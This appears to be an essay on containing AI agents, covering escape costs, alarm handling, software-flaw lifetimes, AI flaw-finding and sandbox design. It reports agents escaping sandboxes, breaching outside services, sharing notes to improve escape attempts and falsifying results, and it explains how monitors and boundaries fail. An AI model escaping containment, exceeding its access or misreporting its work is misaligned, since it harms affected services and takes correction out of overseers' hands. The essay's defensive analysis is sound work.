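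If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a break costs on average

c / p.

People often quote c alone, which produces a false alarm. The run in which Mythos Preview found its most serious OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues couldn't have known beforehand which run would succeed. They made about a thousand runs, at a total cost of just under $20,000. That total is the fair figure to quote, although it also paid for several dozen other findings.

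A break can also look cheap because the tester chose a badly maintained target. Trail of Bits' first escape attempt used a flaw that had been public for weeks. To measure the boundary itself, an owner has to keep the design up to date, let each new model attack it with a generous budget, and record the total spending per success. Ozment and Schechter suggested in *Milk or Wine* in 2006 that the cost of finding a flaw might be a more valuable measure than the number of reports. Owners then had to infer that cost from what people would pay for a flaw, but they can now measure it directly with AI agents.

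### Routine approval and slow stops

A high approval rate is a poor measure of inattention. If 7 percent of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 93 percent, which is roughly the rate Anthropic measured among Claude Code's users. Planting dangerous requests among the ordinary ones is a better test of attention. When Anthropic did this with paid testers, they stopped fewer of the dangerous requests as a session went on, which shows that approval had become routine.

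Alarms are useful only if somebody acts on them in time. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI let a run continue after the alert of June 27. The agents then breached Hugging Face. They also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account at a service that OpenAI did not name, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

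The number of alarms matters as well as the speed of the response. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted for its most serious alerts, a team that needs the full half hour each time can settle two alerts an hour. If five arrive every hour, then after eight hours

8 × (5 − 2) = 24

alerts are unsettled. The team then has to stop a lot of harmless work or start ignoring its own rule. People under pressure to finish a project will be tempted to ignore the rule.

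More alarms may also mean that the monitors have improved, so the count alone is weak evidence about the boundary. A drill is more informative. The owner stages a harmless imitation of an escape without warning the staff, and times how long the agent keeps running. The slowest result matters more than the average, because one slow response is enough for an agent to escape.

### The value behind the boundary

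Ten years after Chromium's first design, people kept much more of their private lives online, so the boundary it drew between web sites had far more to protect. The design would have needed review even if the code had been perfect.

The access that Anthropic gives Claude inside the company has grown in the same way, but within a single year. In April 2026, the company held back Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great, though it expects to release similar models more widely as defenders strengthen their systems. If p is the chance that a boundary fails and V is the loss when it does, the expected loss is

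p × V.

Better training and safeguards might halve p. If wider access makes V ten times larger over the same period, the expected loss is five times what it was.

V is hard to put in dollars, but an operator can list every credential, system and data store that an escaped agent could reach, and update the list whenever someone grants the agent more access. Growth in value that the agent can't reach is a false alarm. For example, a company's customer records may double in importance without weakening a sandbox that never holds the password to them.

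### Old code and new releases

The case for leaving a boundary alone rests partly on the belief that unchanged code gets safer as people find and fix its flaws. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter later tested the belief on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They chose it as a favorable case. If the rate didn't fall even there, it probably wouldn't fall in software whose developers cared less about security.

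The study traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 through the code's history to the releases that introduced them. Of these, 87 (62 percent) had been there since the first version studied. Old code still made up most of the system, as at least 61 percent of the lines in the last version had not changed in seven and a half years.

Reports of flaws in that original code fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95 percent confidence intervals (43 to 73 and 18 to 38) don't overlap, so the decline is unlikely to be chance. It was slow, however. Half of the original flaws that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to come to light. Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven standard models of software reliability, only one of which described the data acceptably. By that model's estimate, people had found 67.6 percent of the original flaws,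 which implies a total of

87 / 0.676 ≈ 129,

or about 42 still waiting to be found in one of the most carefully maintained systems of its time.

Newer code had no fewer flaws per line. Code added in the release after the first had 33 reported flaws per million lines, against 8.6 in the original code, though the additions included security software, which flaw hunters like to examine. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable, but recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. The improvement seems to come from years of removing flaws.

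The trouble with all such counts is that nobody knows how hard people were looking. Fewer reports may mean fewer flaws or fewer searchers, and Ozment and Schechter had no data on the searchers' effort or skill. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, tried to get around this by measuring how long flaws last instead of how many turn up. Across 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects, the average was about four years, ranging from about two in Chromium to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance that a flaw survives for t years is

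e^(−t/4).

About 8 percent would last ten years, and about 0.1 percent would last 27 years. The real lifetimes must be longer, since the data include only flaws that somebody found. The average age of the flaws fixed each year was also rising, because the code was getting older.

Clark and colleagues studied the months after a program's release. For each of 700 releases of 38 popular programs, such as Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server, they compared the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from that flaw to the second. The first interval was longer in 431 releases (62 percent), although one would expect the first flaw to come quickly, while the easy ones are still there. The median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54. They call the initial quiet period the honeymoon, and its median length was 110 days.

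If reports arrived at a constant rate, the first interval would be longer in about half of the releases. The actual figure, 62 percent, is well above that, but successive versions of one program share code and flaws, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 700 independent releases.

In 77 percent of cases, the first flaw found in a new release also affected an earlier version, so good code doesn't explain why the new releases had no known flaws at first. Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers need time to become familiar with a program, and that this matters more in the early months than code quality.

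The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Steady repair can slowly make old code safer, and a new release can still look safer than it is. A clean record in a sandbox's first few months is therefore almost no evidence that it is safe to choose. A long clean record is better evidence, provided that capable people were looking for flaws throughout.

### Cheap flaw-finding

If the honeymoon lasts because attackers don't yet know the software, AI should shorten it. A person may need months to learn a large program, but an agent can start reading the source code on the day of release. The studies of software aging all cover periods before this was possible, so the rates they report may no longer apply.

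An early sign came from OpenBSD itself, where Mythos Preview found a serious flaw that security-minded developers had missed for 27 years. The flaw could let an attacker crash a machine over the network. It was in a feature that OpenBSD added in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's data begin.

This can be good news for defenders. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release of Firefox in April 2026 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. That is about a year and a half of reports at the average rate in Shi and colleagues' data (1,630 in nine years). Mozilla argues that a program has a finite number of defects and that defenders can now find them all. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding one flaw that the maker's automatic tools had missed. That advantage shrinks when the maker's tools can find what an expert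 can. Mozilla also noted that a top human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen, so it doesn't expect future models to discover wholly new kinds.

The argument works for code that doesn't change. New code brings new flaws, and Mozilla concedes that AI-written programs could become too complicated for people to understand. Flaws might then appear as fast as the tools find them.

Finding flaws also doesn't help defenders until somebody fixes them. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. One reader commented that the post reminded them to update Firefox, which they hadn't bothered to do.

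Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, as they did with earlier testing tools, but only after a difficult transition. That transition matters most for a boundary around an agent, because an owner who runs this year's model in last year's sandbox is exposed to easier flaw-finding without getting any of its benefits.

### How far the analogy goes

In nearly all of the older evidence, the attacker was a person on the outside who wrote the attack in advance, and the web page or virtual machine only carried it. An agent is itself the contained program, and it can examine its surroundings, try something, see why it failed and try something else.

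OpenAI's agents differed from a hostile page more in how they built on earlier attempts than in how many attempts they made. A hostile page could also have many tries, because attracting visitors to it cost very little, but it would have made the same attempt each time. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another, so later attempts began with what earlier ones had learned. Memory has a similar effect within a single user's work. Anthropic points out that more and more of an agent's context survives from one session to the next, so hostile instructions that get into it load again at every start. Destroying the virtual machine after each session doesn't help if the operator saves the memory and puts it into the next one.

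People also give agents access because agents are useful, and that access may include the user's files, accounts and company chat. Browser makers never had to consider this for a hostile page, which users had no reason to trust with such access.

However, an outside attacker sets out to break in, whereas most agents are only trying to finish a task. Operators can remove much of an agent's reason to attack by no longer assigning impossible tasks, like some of those in ExploitGym. Browser makers had no comparable way to reduce criminals' motive to attack.

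An agent's owner also has powers that Google never had over Chrome's attackers. The owner can stop the agent, read its reasoning, train it to behave differently, and use an equally capable model to attack the boundary before anyone else does. All these powers have limits. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop one agent in September, and agents in July falsified some of their results. Training can make matters worse if it rewards agents for getting around restrictions.

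Testing with equal models is probably the most valuable of the four. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defense against other models, so that protection improves along with the models it has to contain. Being equal isn't enough, though. Suppose a boundary has 20 flaws. The owner's tester finds and fixes each with probability t, and the agent finds each with probability a. If these are independent, the chance that the agent finds at least one flaw the tester missed is

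1 − (1 − a(1 − t))²⁰.

With a = t = 0.9, this is about 85 percent. If the owner raises t to 0.99 by searching harder, it falls to about 17 percent. The tester therefore has to be more thorough than the agent. This is feasible because the owner can choose the budget, give the tester the source code and start first.

In practice, the result may be better than this, because two copies of the same model tend to find the same flaws, so the agent will often miss the flaws that the tester missed. This overlap helps the owner less if the agent has much longer to search or if the tester doesn't report everything it finds. It also makes it harder to use two searches to estimate how many flaws remain.

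### Hard limits and constant rebuilding

Many security engineers would say that a small, well-tested hard limit can stay effective through many generations of models. A credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, however skilled the agent is. seL4's proof relies on no assumption about skill. Carlini and colleagues distinguish measures that make an attack tedious from measures that impose a hard barrier. They expect the first kind to weaken considerably, because tedium doesn't stop models, and hard barriers to remain important.

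Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them because of the kernel's layers of defense. It did succeed when it started with an ordinary user's rights on the machine, combining two, three or four flaws to gain full control. An agent with a tool for running code already has access to the machine, so the second result is more relevant to containment.

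The opposite view is that owners must expect to rebuild every layer as models improve. QEMU is the best example, since it was the standard choice until an agent escaped it three times in one set of tests. Newer software can be vulnerable too. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a production hypervisor program written in a memory-safe language, the kind of program that operators now adopt for agents. The flaw could let a guest corrupt the host's memory, though the model couldn't turn it into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues think future models will require a much broader, ground-up rethinking of computer security.

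The stronger argument for rebuilding is that the work inside a boundary changes, even if the boundary itself is perfect. People add connections, share folders and approve new services, each for a sensible reason. Cowork and OpenAI's package service failed at openings their owners made on purpose.

But rebuilding carries a risk that its supporters tend to leave out. A new layer is new code, and a first few months without an incident prove little. The standard components Anthropic used held up better than the parts it wrote itself, and an agent found a gap in OpenAI's first rebuild within weeks. An owner who replaces everything for each new model will always be relying on software that hardly anyone has tested.

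The two views disagree less when the limit is considered separately from the openings in it. The evidence favors keeping the limit small and stable, and reviewing the openings every time the model or its work changes. Owners could test whether the limit itself can last by giving each new model the same fully patched small virtual machine, with the same settings and a large budget, and recording what an escape costs. If the first view is right, the cost should stay prohibitively high for each new model, and if the second is right, it should fall much as the cost of solving AISI's Zero Energy did between two models. Trail of Bits' single failed run against Firecracker is a first step toward such a test.
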